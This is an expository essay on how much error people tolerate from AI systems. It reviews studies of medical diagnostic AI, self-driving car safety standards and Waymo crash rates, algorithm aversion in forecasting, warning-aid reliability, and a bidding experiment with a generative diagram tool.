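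Some systems for chest X-rays nearly meet the public's demand for no misses. When their thresholds are set for use without a radiologist, their sensitivity is above 99%, but their specificity is only 28% to 67%, so they wrongly flag 33% to 72% of normal images. Regulators have accepted much lower sensitivity. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* finds that products approved in Japan have sensitivities from 55% to 100% and specificities from 2.2% to 97.6%.

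More general systems must choose among many diagnoses. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, presented in October 2026 with a paper in *Science*, uses a language model to simulate a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the evaluation, in which the doctor or AI starts with a short case summary and has to ask for everything else. A second model reveals a finding only in reply to a specific question. The 304 cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are hard to diagnose.

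According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The system's error rate was therefore 17% to 20%, about three times the 6.8% that the Copenhagen staff would accept from AI. The doctors' error rate on the same cases was 53% to 64%. Whether someone would accept MAI-DxO thus depends on whether they hold it to a fixed error limit or compare it with these doctors.

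The comparison may make the AI look better than it is. The news site TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases in a real hospital (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). Results on hard cases also can't show how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in someone with an ordinary complaint. The simulation didn't establish whether patients would fare better (EconoTimes, 2026, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*). Microsoft is now working with a Boston hospital on a study with real patients.

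*AI medical chatbots* (Salisbury, 2026) cites a study in which chatbots that do well on written cases reached the right diagnosis only 35% of the time when they had to talk to real people. MAI-DxO is a different kind of system, and its test requires it to ask good questions, but its simulated partner never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question.

### Loosening the checks step by step

A regulator doesn't have to choose an acceptable error rate in advance. It can let an AI system start under close supervision and relax the checks as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with a program from the company Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue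 initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

- A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it.
- Up to the 500th prescription, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

This arrangement suits people who, like the macular patients, care a great deal about a second check. It works only if the physician disagrees with the program when it is wrong. Tajima, in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, models the error rate that remains after a human has seen the AI's advice as

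$$\text{error} = \text{reliance} \times (1 - A)$$

where A is the AI's accuracy and reliance is the share of its recommendations that the person follows. For inexperienced nurses with complex tasks, the model requires an accuracy of about 89% to keep errors below 10%. At that accuracy it has the nurses follow about 94% of recommendations, right or wrong, so their check removes very few errors. The numbers are only illustrative, because they rest partly on assumptions and partly on experiments in which laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates. An experienced physician whose whole job is to review prescriptions should catch more.

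The size of the stages also limits what Utah can learn. If 1% of the program's prescriptions were seriously wrong, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 contained no such error, so a clean first stage is weak evidence of safety. After 500 prescriptions, the chance of having seen none drops below 1%. But if the error occurred only once in 1,000 prescriptions, there would still be a 61% chance of finding none in 500 reviews, even if the physician never overlooked anything. That risk is probably tolerable for acne creams, but for chest pain, where the Swedish public wants no misses, a regulator would need to review far more cases before relaxing the checks.

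## Self-driving cars and trains: how safe is safe enough

When a self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian, someone may die within seconds, while a patient with a wrong diagnosis may still get a second opinion. The car's software constantly predicts what the objects around it are and where they will move next. Outsiders can't count the wrong predictions, most of which do no harm, so researchers usually ask people how many crashes or deaths they would accept. The answers are about the consequences of errors and can't be converted into an error rate.

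### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, derived an acceptable risk from a survey of 499 people in China, a convenience sample from Tianjin according to Insurance Journal (2018). Of these, 260 imagined a future in which cars drive themselves, and the other 239 answered about ordinary cars. Everyone rated each of a series of death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people a year to 1 in 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers didn't ask how much safer than a human a self-driving car should be.

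A follow-up by the same first author, Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, sets out the calculation. The acceptance rate A is the share of people who chose one of the last two answers. For each type of car, the researchers fitted a curve that relates A to the yearly risk of death R:

$$A_{\text{human}} = -0.079\,\ln R - 0.535 \qquad A_{\text{self-driving}} = -0.072\,\ln R - 0.539$$

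Setting A to 0.5 and solving for R gives the risk that half of the people would accept. Dividing this risk for human drivers by the risk for self-driving cars shows how many times safer self-driving cars would have to be.

| Share of people who accept the risk | Deaths a year per 10 million people, human drivers | Deaths a year per 10 million people, self-driving cars | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 81 | 3.3 |
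| 50% | 21 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 6 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.075 | 6.4 |

The ratios average 4.7 across acceptance rates from 30% to 80%, which led to the conclusion that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe. The figures in the last row are extrapolations, because the lowest risk in the survey was 1 death per 10 million people.

This large multiple comes from a fairly small difference of opinion. At the same death rate, roughly 10 percentage points fewer people accepted self-driving cars than human drivers. But acceptance changes so little with the death rate that making self-driving cars ten times safer raises it by only 17 points, so closing the 10-point gap takes a fourfold improvement. If the gap had been 5 points, twice as safe would have been enough. The acceptance curves also have no threshold at which the public switches from rejection to acceptance, although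 Insurance Journal reports that people won't accept the technology unless it is about four to five times as safe as human drivers.

The multiple compares the death rate people would accept from self-driving cars with the rate they would accept from human drivers, and they are very strict about both. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, instead applied it to the actual global rate of 17.4 deaths per 100,000 people and arrived at an acceptable rate of about three to five. Half of the Chinese respondents would accept only 0.05 per 100,000 from self-driving cars. The World Health Organization's estimate of China's actual rate was 18.8, about 376 times that figure and about 90 times what half of the respondents would accept from human drivers. According to the fitted curve, only 14% of people find the existing death toll acceptable, yet hardly anyone in China avoids the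 roads. Like the Germans who stated error ceilings for credit scoring, the respondents seem to have described the risk they would like, so the ratio between the two accepted rates is more informative than either rate alone.

Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found an average ratio of 5.5 for deaths. For injuries, the ratio was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries.

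They then asked Korean students to imagine taking a taxi that was as safe as human drivers are on average. Willingness to ride averaged 6.1 out of 10 with a human driver and 4.6 in a self-driving taxi. When another group read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, willingness averaged 5.6, no longer significantly below that for the human driver. This fits the earlier ratio but doesn't confirm it, because nobody rated a taxi that was two or three times as safe.

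Students also trusted the self-driving taxi's driving less (5.1 against 6.2), even though it was equally safe. As with medical AI, doubt about the true risk may partly explain the stricter standard.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

People who usually drive may compare a self-driving car with their own driving instead of with the average driver's. Suppose the average driver has 4 crashes per million miles. Anna has the same rate but believes hers is only 1.4. A self-driving car with 2 crashes per million miles would halve her risk, but she turns it down because she thinks it would make her less safe. She wants a car about three times as safe as the average driver because that is how safe she believes she is.

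In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) looked for this effect in a representative sample of 1,745 Americans. Half said how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it with a service such as Uber. The other half answered the same question about a human driver working for the service. Each participant also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they did. The median answer was 66%, close to Anna's opinion of herself.

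Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. People who thought they were safer drivers demanded safer cars. The odds of accepting a car that avoids 75% of accidents were 77% lower among people who believed they drove more safely than such a car.

Some of this self-confidence may be accurate. If nine drivers each have 2 crashes per million miles and a tenth has 22, the average is 4, and nine of the ten drivers are better than average. A self-driving car with 3 crashes per million miles would crash less often than the average but more often than most of the drivers it replaced. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, doubts that being safer than the average driver would satisfy most drivers.

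Shariff and colleagues therefore asked another 896 Americans to rank themselves among all drivers. Only half of all drivers can be in the safer half, however many crashes the worst drivers cause. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, so many respondents must be wrong.

The third study tested whether correcting this belief makes people less demanding. Half of 1,925 online workers first read that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. On average, they placed themselves above 61% of drivers, compared with 73% in the other group. They demanded less of human drivers, but not significantly less of self-driving cars. Across both groups, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

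This result suggests that overconfidence explains people's standards for human drivers better than their standards for self-driving cars. In the second study, too, among people who thought they were safer than 75% of drivers, the odds of accepting a driver at that level were 80% lower for a human and 46% lower for a self-driving car. Some of the link between self-ratings and standards could also come from how people use sliders, since people who tend to choose high numbers will rate themselves highly and demand high safety. Also, a passenger who orders a taxi isn't choosing between the car's driving and their own.

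Strict safety standards could lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation RAND that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than average, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. That benefit depends on people using the cars, and few respondents said they would use them at that level of safety.

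### People near railway tracks

In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) studied how people judge the individual detection errors that can lead to a crash, which surveys about crash rates don't show. He ran three experiments, each with 33 laypeople. Participants saw 48 sequences of ten images with people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked everyone an AI had supposedly detected, though Müller had placed the highlights by hand. Participants rated how well the AI had done on each sequence from 0 to 100.

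The average rating in the first experiment was 95.0 when the highlights covered everyone. The table gives the ratings for sequences with misses. People counted as hard to see if they were small, faint, partly hidden or in an unusual posture compared with others in the same sequence.

| | Missed people hard to see | Missed people easy to see |
|---|---|---|
| All sequences with misses | 66.2 | 53.9 |
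| Misses in 2 of the 10 images | 73.4 | 64.3 |
| Misses in 3 images | 65.6 | 45.3 |
| Misses in 4 to 9 images | 63.6 | 48.6 |
| Misses in all 10 images | 61.3 | 54.3 |
| 1 person present | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 2 to 4 people present | 72.6 | 50.8 |
| 5 to 7 people present | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| 8 or more people present | 58.7 | 55.3 |

Participants lowered the AI's rating by 29 points when it missed people who were hard to see, and by another 12 when it missed people in plain view. They made some allowance for difficulty, but still penalised the AI heavily for the harder cases.

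Participants' ratings depended only loosely on how often the AI missed a person. They were more lenient when it missed someone in only two images, but beyond that the number made no significant difference, and an AI that missed a person in all ten images was rated about the same as one that missed them in three. Ratings were lowest when the AI missed the only person present and higher when there were also a few people it could detect. They fell again for groups of eight or more, probably because those sequences often showed people in danger, for example crossing the tracks.

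Ratings depended most on where the missed person was. For people who were hard to see, ratings averaged 36.3 if they were in the train's path and less than 40 metres away, and 81.9 if they were beside the tracks and more than 80 metres away. Müller had told participants that the AI could not assess danger and only had to detect people. She warns that safety auditors might likewise mark a detector down for failing at a job that belongs to another part of the system. But it makes sense for anyone deciding whether to let the train run to care more about a miss that could kill someone.

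The 12-point difference between easy and hard cases may partly reflect danger rather than sympathy for a difficult task. People who are hard to see tend to be further away, so the train may still have time to brake.

False alarms, such as a highlight on a safety vest, bothered participants less than misses did. In the second experiment, false alarms lowered the average rating from 95.1 to 78.8, while misses lowered it to 65.3. When Müller compared only people and objects outside the train's path, misses were rated lower than false alarms only if they were close to the train. In the third experiment, adding a false alarm to a sequence that already contained a miss lowered the rating by 6 points, compared with 16 for false alarms alone in the second experiment.

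The ratings also depended on how Müller asked for them. When the highlights left out people in plain view, participants gave the whole sequence 53.9, but their ratings of its individual images averaged 69.0. This 15-point difference is larger than the one between easy and hard cases. Neither rating shows whether a participant would let the AI drive a train.

### What driverless taxis achieve

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so their safety record can be compared with what people say they demand. The best evidence concerns Waymo, a sister company of Google. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Its researchers used 736 crash reports that operators had to file with the federal road safety agency between July 2021 and December 2024,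 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Operators of driverless cars must report even slight contact, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) lists the underlying rates.

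Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo takes the human baseline from police records for similar roads and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 3.2 |
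| Crashes with any injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 5.6 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 19 |

Waymo's figure for all injuries relies on an estimate that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, its cars would appear about 3.8 times as safe as human drivers instead of 5.6. However, the independent study also found a large advantage, with 81% fewer injury crashes, which makes the cars about five times as safe, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

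The figure for serious injuries is less precise, because it is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Even if Waymo was lucky and 9 crashes would be more typical, its cars would still be more than six times as safe. The count may be slightly too low, since it leaves out cases for which Waymo hasn't obtained a police report.

By these figures, Waymo meets the Chinese and Korean respondents' demands for injuries (2.4 and 4.0 times as safe) and comes close to the 3.5 they wanted for property damage. It is still unknown whether Waymo is as safe as they wanted when it comes to deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that a reliable comparison of fatal crashes would take billions of miles. Waymo's cars may already be about as safe as many people believe themselves to be. Waymo's reduction in crashes is 68%, and the median American thinks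 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them.

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies by city. The IIHS researchers found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, or about four times as safe, and 35% fewer in San Francisco, or about 1.5 times as safe. In Austin they found slightly more crashes than with human drivers, but that result is based on few miles. The results apply only to Waymo. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS considers federal monitoring inadequate for a large expansion of driverless cars.

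### After rides and after accidents

Waymo's cars have driven roughly four fifths of their driverless miles since the end of 2024, so a growing number of people evidently accept the risk. But these passengers chose to ride, so we can't tell from their trips how many people refuse. Liu, Wang and Vincent note that their participants had no experience of a real self-driving car, and suggest giving people rides before asking what risk they accept. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who quickly became comfortable, and then perhaps too trusting. These anecdotes are weak evidence, but they would fit the results for the rain forecasts, which people judged more leniently when they had used them.

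The evidence that accidents increase fear is somewhat better. *3 Questions* (Dizikes, 2017) reports that 78% of Americans were afraid to ride in a self-driving car in a 2017 survey by the American Automobile Association. Shariff and colleagues report that the share was 63% in October 2017 and rose to 73% in April 2018, after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. The crashes probably contributed to the rise, which only partly reversed the earlier fall. These polls date from before most Americans could take a driverless taxi.

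A good overall record doesn't prevent outrage over individual accidents. After Waymo cars hit animals in San Francisco, residents protested and a local politician called for a public vote on whether driverless cars may operate there, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

Shariff and colleagues suggest that people react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. They describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm, even though the second vaccine fails about half as often in total. If people judge self-driving cars the same way, a car that prevents many ordinary crashes but occasionally causes one that a human driver would have avoided may meet more resistance than its crash rate justifies. Shariff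 and colleagues therefore advise manufacturers to put less emphasis on safety in their promises and more on benefits such as an easier commute.

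## Forecasts and warning aids: what people do after seeing errors

Unlike the surveys about self-driving cars, forecasting experiments pay people less if they turn down the better option. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five such experiments and introduced the term.

### Betting on a model or on oneself

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer. They read details of real former MBA students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile rank in performance among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Three groups first practised on 15 students and learned the right answer after each one. One group saw how its own forecasts turned out, one saw the model's forecasts, and one saw both. A fourth group had no practice. Everyone then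 chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

Another experiment, with 1,036 people online, was about ranking American states from 1 to 50 by their number of departing airline passengers. Here the model was much better than people, with an average error of about 4 ranks compared with 8. *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings* recalculate from the original data how many people chose the model:

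| What people had seen | Chose the model, students | Chose the model, airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

People who had seen the model's errors chose it much less often, while seeing their own errors made no detectable difference. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's forecasts and their own had watched the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allow the comparison, Dietvorst and colleagues found that even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen its forecasts. In the fourth, a smaller version of the airline experiment, the difference was not statistically significant.

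Pride in their own forecasts only partly explains why people avoid a model after seeing its errors. In a further experiment, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and seeing the model's errors still made them less likely to choose it. But more of them chose the model than in the first experiment, where the alternative was their own judgement.

### What people learned from the errors

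The model in the student task was not very good. Its forecasts came within 5 percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time, so by the standard that determined people's pay, its error rate was 82%. People's own error rate was 86%, and someone naming percentiles at random would have had one of about 90%. People who lost faith in the model after 15 practice rounds were right that it was worse than they had thought:

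| Forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth | Model | Own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 18% | 14% |
| Estimate by people who saw no forecasts | 47% | 37% |
| Estimate by people who saw the model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Estimate by people who saw both | 37% | 32% |

People who saw only the model's forecasts estimated its accuracy best, but they overestimated their own, having had no practice that might have corrected them. The choices of people who saw both the model's forecasts and their own are harder to explain, because 77% of them bet on their own forecasts even though, on average, they still thought the model was slightly more accurate. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in both also chose the human, so people apparently had to think the model was clearly better before they would give up their own judgement.

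Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. The experiments support a slightly weaker claim, because people started out expecting more of the model. In the airline task, people without practice expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right and themselves to get 17. The model actually got 6 and people got 2, so the model fell further short of expectations.

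People may also be more forgiving of their own errors than of other people's. When the human forecaster was a stranger, people who saw only the stranger's forecasts were 0.3 points less confident in them, on a five-point scale, than people who saw none. The corresponding drop for the model was only slightly larger, at 0.4 points.

The stakes were also low. Choosing their own forecasts cost participants about 40 cents on average in the student task and 20 cents in the airline task. Some may have been willing to pay that for the fun of betting on themselves.

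### Aversion and appreciation

Without practice, most people in both tasks chose the model, so "algorithm aversion" is a misleading name if it suggests a general dislike of algorithms. MIT's *How we really judge AI* contrasts the 2015 experiments with a 2019 paper on "algorithm appreciation" by Logg, Minson and Moore. In the 2019 experiments, people estimated a quantity in a picture, the popularity of songs or how attracted one person would be to another, then received advice and could revise their answer. They followed the advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

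The two sets of results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards advice from a source whose errors they hadn't seen, while Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one forecaster, and some groups had seen errors first. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with expertise in forecasting.

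Experiments that compare people's reliance on advice before and after an error have found similar results. *Understanding algorithm aversion* reports no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice, people's use of automated advice fell more than their use of human advice. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers until they saw them err. The difference that then appeared went away if the adviser showed that it could learn.

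In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had 87 people make a series of forecasts with an adviser that was good overall but sometimes wrong. The results did not confirm algorithm aversion, but with so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 people and finds a modest average preference for humans over AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. If ratings of AI and of the human alternative form two bell curves that far apart, a randomly chosen AI rating will be higher than a randomly chosen human rating 44% of the time. The review also argues that resistance to AI depends on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. For example, some studies require people to give up their own forecast entirely, whereas *Not So Averse After All* uses a different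 measure.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. These changes tend to make the forecasts worse, but the result can still be better than if people had rejected the algorithm. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combines 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion and reports a small average benefit of 0.23. Time pressure may also reduce aversion. Jung and Seiter (2021), listed in *Replication report resources* as a replication of the airline experiment, tested 1,840 people and found less aversion among those who had to hurry. Letting people choose the data that the algorithm used made no difference.

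### Tasks that seem subjective

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for tasks that seem objective, such as analysing data. They ran four online experiments with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000. When the researchers presented a subjective task as one that depends on measurable facts, people became more willing to leave it to an algorithm.

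In subjective tasks, people seem to doubt that an algorithm has the necessary abilities, which isn't the same as tolerating fewer errors. It is often unclear what would count as an error in these tasks, so people can't compare an algorithm's error rate with a human's. The subject matter alone doesn't determine whether people accept an algorithm's advice, since Logg and colleagues found that people followed it even about romantic attraction. Their participants were estimating a number, which may have made the task seem more objective.

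The review that MIT describes, which covers 163 earlier studies, concludes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans, by about half a standard deviation. For example, people might want personal treatment when they apply for credit, and so prefer a bank clerk to a credit score even if everybody agreed that the score predicts defaults better.

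### A chance of being exactly right

People's reactions also depend on the size of the errors. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) propose that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to error. As Chicago Booth explains it, the difference between a perfect forecast and one off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts off by 10 and by 12.

One can write the displeasure P that an error of size e causes as

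$$P(e) = e^{\alpha}$$

If α is 1, each extra unit of error is as bad as the one before. If α is above 1, each extra unit is worse than the one before, and if α is below 1, each is less bad. Many statistical models minimise squared error, which corresponds to an α of 2.

Suppose one forecaster is always off by 1, and another is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Both have an average error of 1.

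| Average displeasure | Always off by 1 | Off by 0 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| α = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| α = ½ | 1 | 0.71 |

A person with an α of ½ prefers the second forecaster, and would still like it at least as much as the steady one if its bad forecasts were off by 4 instead of 2. This person would therefore accept twice the steady forecaster's average error in exchange for an even chance of a perfect forecast.

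In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025), 501 people learned to predict the output of a "number machine" over 20 practice rounds, then chose between their own prediction and a model's for a paid round. When the model was always off by 1, 36% of people chose it, compared with 51% when it was off by 0 or 2 equally often. Using either model earned people 90 cents on average, because they lost 10 cents for each unit of error.

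If every prediction that is not exactly right counts as an error, the first model has an error rate of 100% and the second has one of 50%. People seem to react partly to this rate, even in tasks where a close prediction is almost as useful as an exact one. Many participants also preferred their own predictions to those of either model, although only 11 of the 501 had done better than the model during practice.

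The experiment was one of 16 in which Dietvorst looked for diminishing sensitivity to error. In one, people saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had. The average was 3.2 and the most common number was 5. Asked to predict the next flower, 68% gave an answer at or very near 5. Answering 5 has the best chance of being exactly right but a larger average error than answering 4. In another experiment, people rated how happy they would be with various errors on a nine-point scale. The first unit of error lowered their happiness by 2.3 points, and no later unit lowered it by more than about 1. For a bet on a die, the first unit lowered happiness by 5.25 points and later units hardly lowered it further, presumably because a near miss at dice is worth nothing.

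In two experiments, about 87% of people chose a model that was usually exactly right but sometimes far off over one that minimised squared error. In one of them, the popular model even paid about 6 cents less on average. These results are weaker evidence than they look because the popular model also had the smaller average error in both experiments, 2.3 compared with 3.2 in the one where it paid less. Somebody who minded every unit of error equally would have made the same choice. The number machine experiment is the better test because the average errors were equal.

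People can prefer a model that is never exactly right to one that sometimes is, if its errors are smaller. When Dietvorst offered people a choice between a model that was always off by 1 and one that was right in 2 cases out of 10 but off by 4 or 8 in the rest, 92% chose the first.

Diminishing sensitivity implies that people will be least tolerant of algorithms in unpredictable tasks, where even the best possible algorithm is rarely exactly right. Dietvorst and Bharti found that as they made a task less predictable, more people switched from the algorithm to their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, apparently because they hoped for a perfect answer.

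### Handing over the forecast for one crop and not the other

Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how 611 people reacted to different kinds of error. Participants predicted how much water two invented crops would need, which depended on sunshine, temperature and wind. They got a hint about which of these mattered for an easy crop, but had to work out the rule for a hard one themselves. After studying 20 examples and practising for 10 rounds, they decided in each of 10 paid rounds whether to hand either prediction to an AI system whose record they had seen.

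The researchers also added random variation that neither people nor the AI could predict. In some groups, it was up to 5 units in either direction in every round. In other groups, there was none in four out of five rounds, but it could reach 27 units in the rest. An AI that knew the exact rule would therefore be slightly off in nearly every round with the first kind of variation, and exactly right in 80% of rounds with the second. Its average error would be almost the same, at about 2.5 and 2.7 units.

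| Predictions handed to the best possible AI | Small errors almost every time | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Easy crop | 46% | 52% |
| Hard crop | 78% | 71% |

If people valued exact answers above all, they would have preferred the AI with rare large errors for both crops. For the hard crop, they tended to prefer the other AI, although the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk and skill with numbers. Erlei and colleagues attribute this to people's confidence in themselves. Most rounds had no chance variation, so the rule seemed easier to learn, and people trusted their own predictions more even though these were no better. The result doesn't refute diminishing sensitivity, because the design changed both the pattern of the AI's errors and how easily people could learn the task.

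For the easy crop, people kept about half of the predictions for themselves, even though their average error was 8 to 9 units and the AI's was about 2.5. They were much more willing to hand predictions to the AI for the hard crop, where they had no hint and made larger errors. People's tolerance of the AI's errors therefore depended heavily on how well they thought they could do the task themselves.

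How often people handed over a crop to the AI also depended on its errors on the other crop, which should have been irrelevant. In some groups, the AI used the correct rule for the easy crop but made large avoidable errors on the hard one. People then handed over the easy crop less often, 35% of the time instead of 46%, or 41% instead of 52%, depending on the kind of chance variation. When the AI was instead bad at the easy crop and good at the hard one, people handed over the hard crop more often in one version (82% instead of 71%) and about as often in the other.

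These people had seen 30 rounds of the AI's predictions for each crop, so they had little reason to judge it on one crop by its record on the other, though that would be reasonable for someone who knew little about the system. The two records may have been easy to confuse because both tasks were about watering crops. If a product does several things, each function may not have its own acceptable error rate, because some users can abandon a good function when another is weak.

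### When a warning aid is worse than none

Engineers who design alarms and other warning aids instead ask whether a person does the job better with the aid than without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find the reliability below which an aid stops helping. Reliability is the share of cases in which the aid is right, or one minus its error rate.

Wickens and Dixon took 35 data points from 20 studies in which people did a task with an imperfect diagnostic aid. Each point paired the aid's reliability with how much better or worse people did with it than without it. A straight line fitted to the points crossed zero at a reliability of about 70%, so people were, on average, better off without an aid that was wrong more than about 30% of the time. The uncertainty is about 14 percentage points either way, so the break-even error rate could be anywhere from 16% to 44%.

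A simple model shows why a single threshold can't fit every task. Suppose a person is right in a share h of cases without help, the aid is right in a share R, and the person follows the aid in a share s of cases regardless of whether it is right. The change in the person's accuracy is then

$$s\,(R - h)$$

The aid helps only if it is more accurate than the person using it. If someone who is right 80% of the time follows a 70% reliable aid in half of all cases, their accuracy falls to 75%, while the accuracy of someone who is right 60% of the time rises to 65%. This calculation leaves out the time and attention an aid can save for other work, which may make a less accurate one worthwhile.

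It does fit another of Wickens and Dixon's findings, that reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload. Busy people presumably follow an aid more often, which raises s and so increases both the benefit of a good aid and the damage from a bad one.

In principle, even an aid with 65% accuracy need not make people's decisions worse, because they can ignore it. In the bell-curve model, someone who is right 80% of the time alone can reach about 81.5% with such an aid if its errors are unrelated to theirs and they let it sway them only when their own evidence is weak, and by the right amount. An aid therefore becomes harmful when people follow it more than its accuracy justifies. People accept too many errors from aids below the threshold, but in the forecasting experiments they often rejected a model that would have earned them more.

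People can therefore reject a useful aid or accept one that isn't useful. An aid with a 25% error rate meets the 70% accuracy threshold for usefulness, but its error rate is about four times what the German public said it would accept for credit scoring and similar predictions. The email assistant that was wrong half the time falls below the threshold, yet people who had used the version prone to false alarms rated it 5.65 out of 7. People who bid for a turn with an imperfect generative tool use a different standard, because a low enough price can make up for a high error rate.

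The 70% figure is also a poor guide when the event is rare. In the screening example with 20 sick people among 1,000, a system that catches 70% of the sick and clears 70% of the healthy would find 14 sick people but also flag 294 healthy ones. Fewer than 5% of its flags would be right, and people using it would soon learn to ignore them.

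## Diagrams drawn by generative AI: what people pay at error rates of 10%, 30% and 50%

Users of generative AI have to put a request into words, so a bad result may be the tool's fault or their own, whereas users of a warning aid or a forecasting model only have to decide whether to believe it. Anthis and colleagues studied generative AI using simple diagrams like those in slide presentations, where anyone can see whether the boxes and arrows are in the right places.

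### Ten demonstrations, then eight bids

The 577 participants were American adults, recruited with quotas for age, gender and race. They first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. For each one, they saw a sketch of the diagram and a prompt written by a hypothetical person, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. Each correct guess earned them 10 cents. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a complication such as a fork.

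The tool failed one, three or five times. For some participants it failed on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complex. Everyone then saw a summary showing the percentage of errors, so nobody had to rely on memory.

Participants then bid from equal budgets for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. Those who bought a turn had to write the prompt themselves, and they learned their results only at the end. Their bids could therefore depend only on the demonstrations and on their existing beliefs about AI and their own skill.

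### Why it pays to bid honestly

A bid determines only whether a person buys a turn, because a random draw sets the price. Suppose a turn is worth *v* cents to someone, which is their chance of success times 50. When every price from 0 to 50 cents is equally likely, the average gain in cents from a bid of *b* is

$$\frac{1}{50}\int_0^b (v-r)\,dr = \frac{v^2-(v-b)^2}{100}$$

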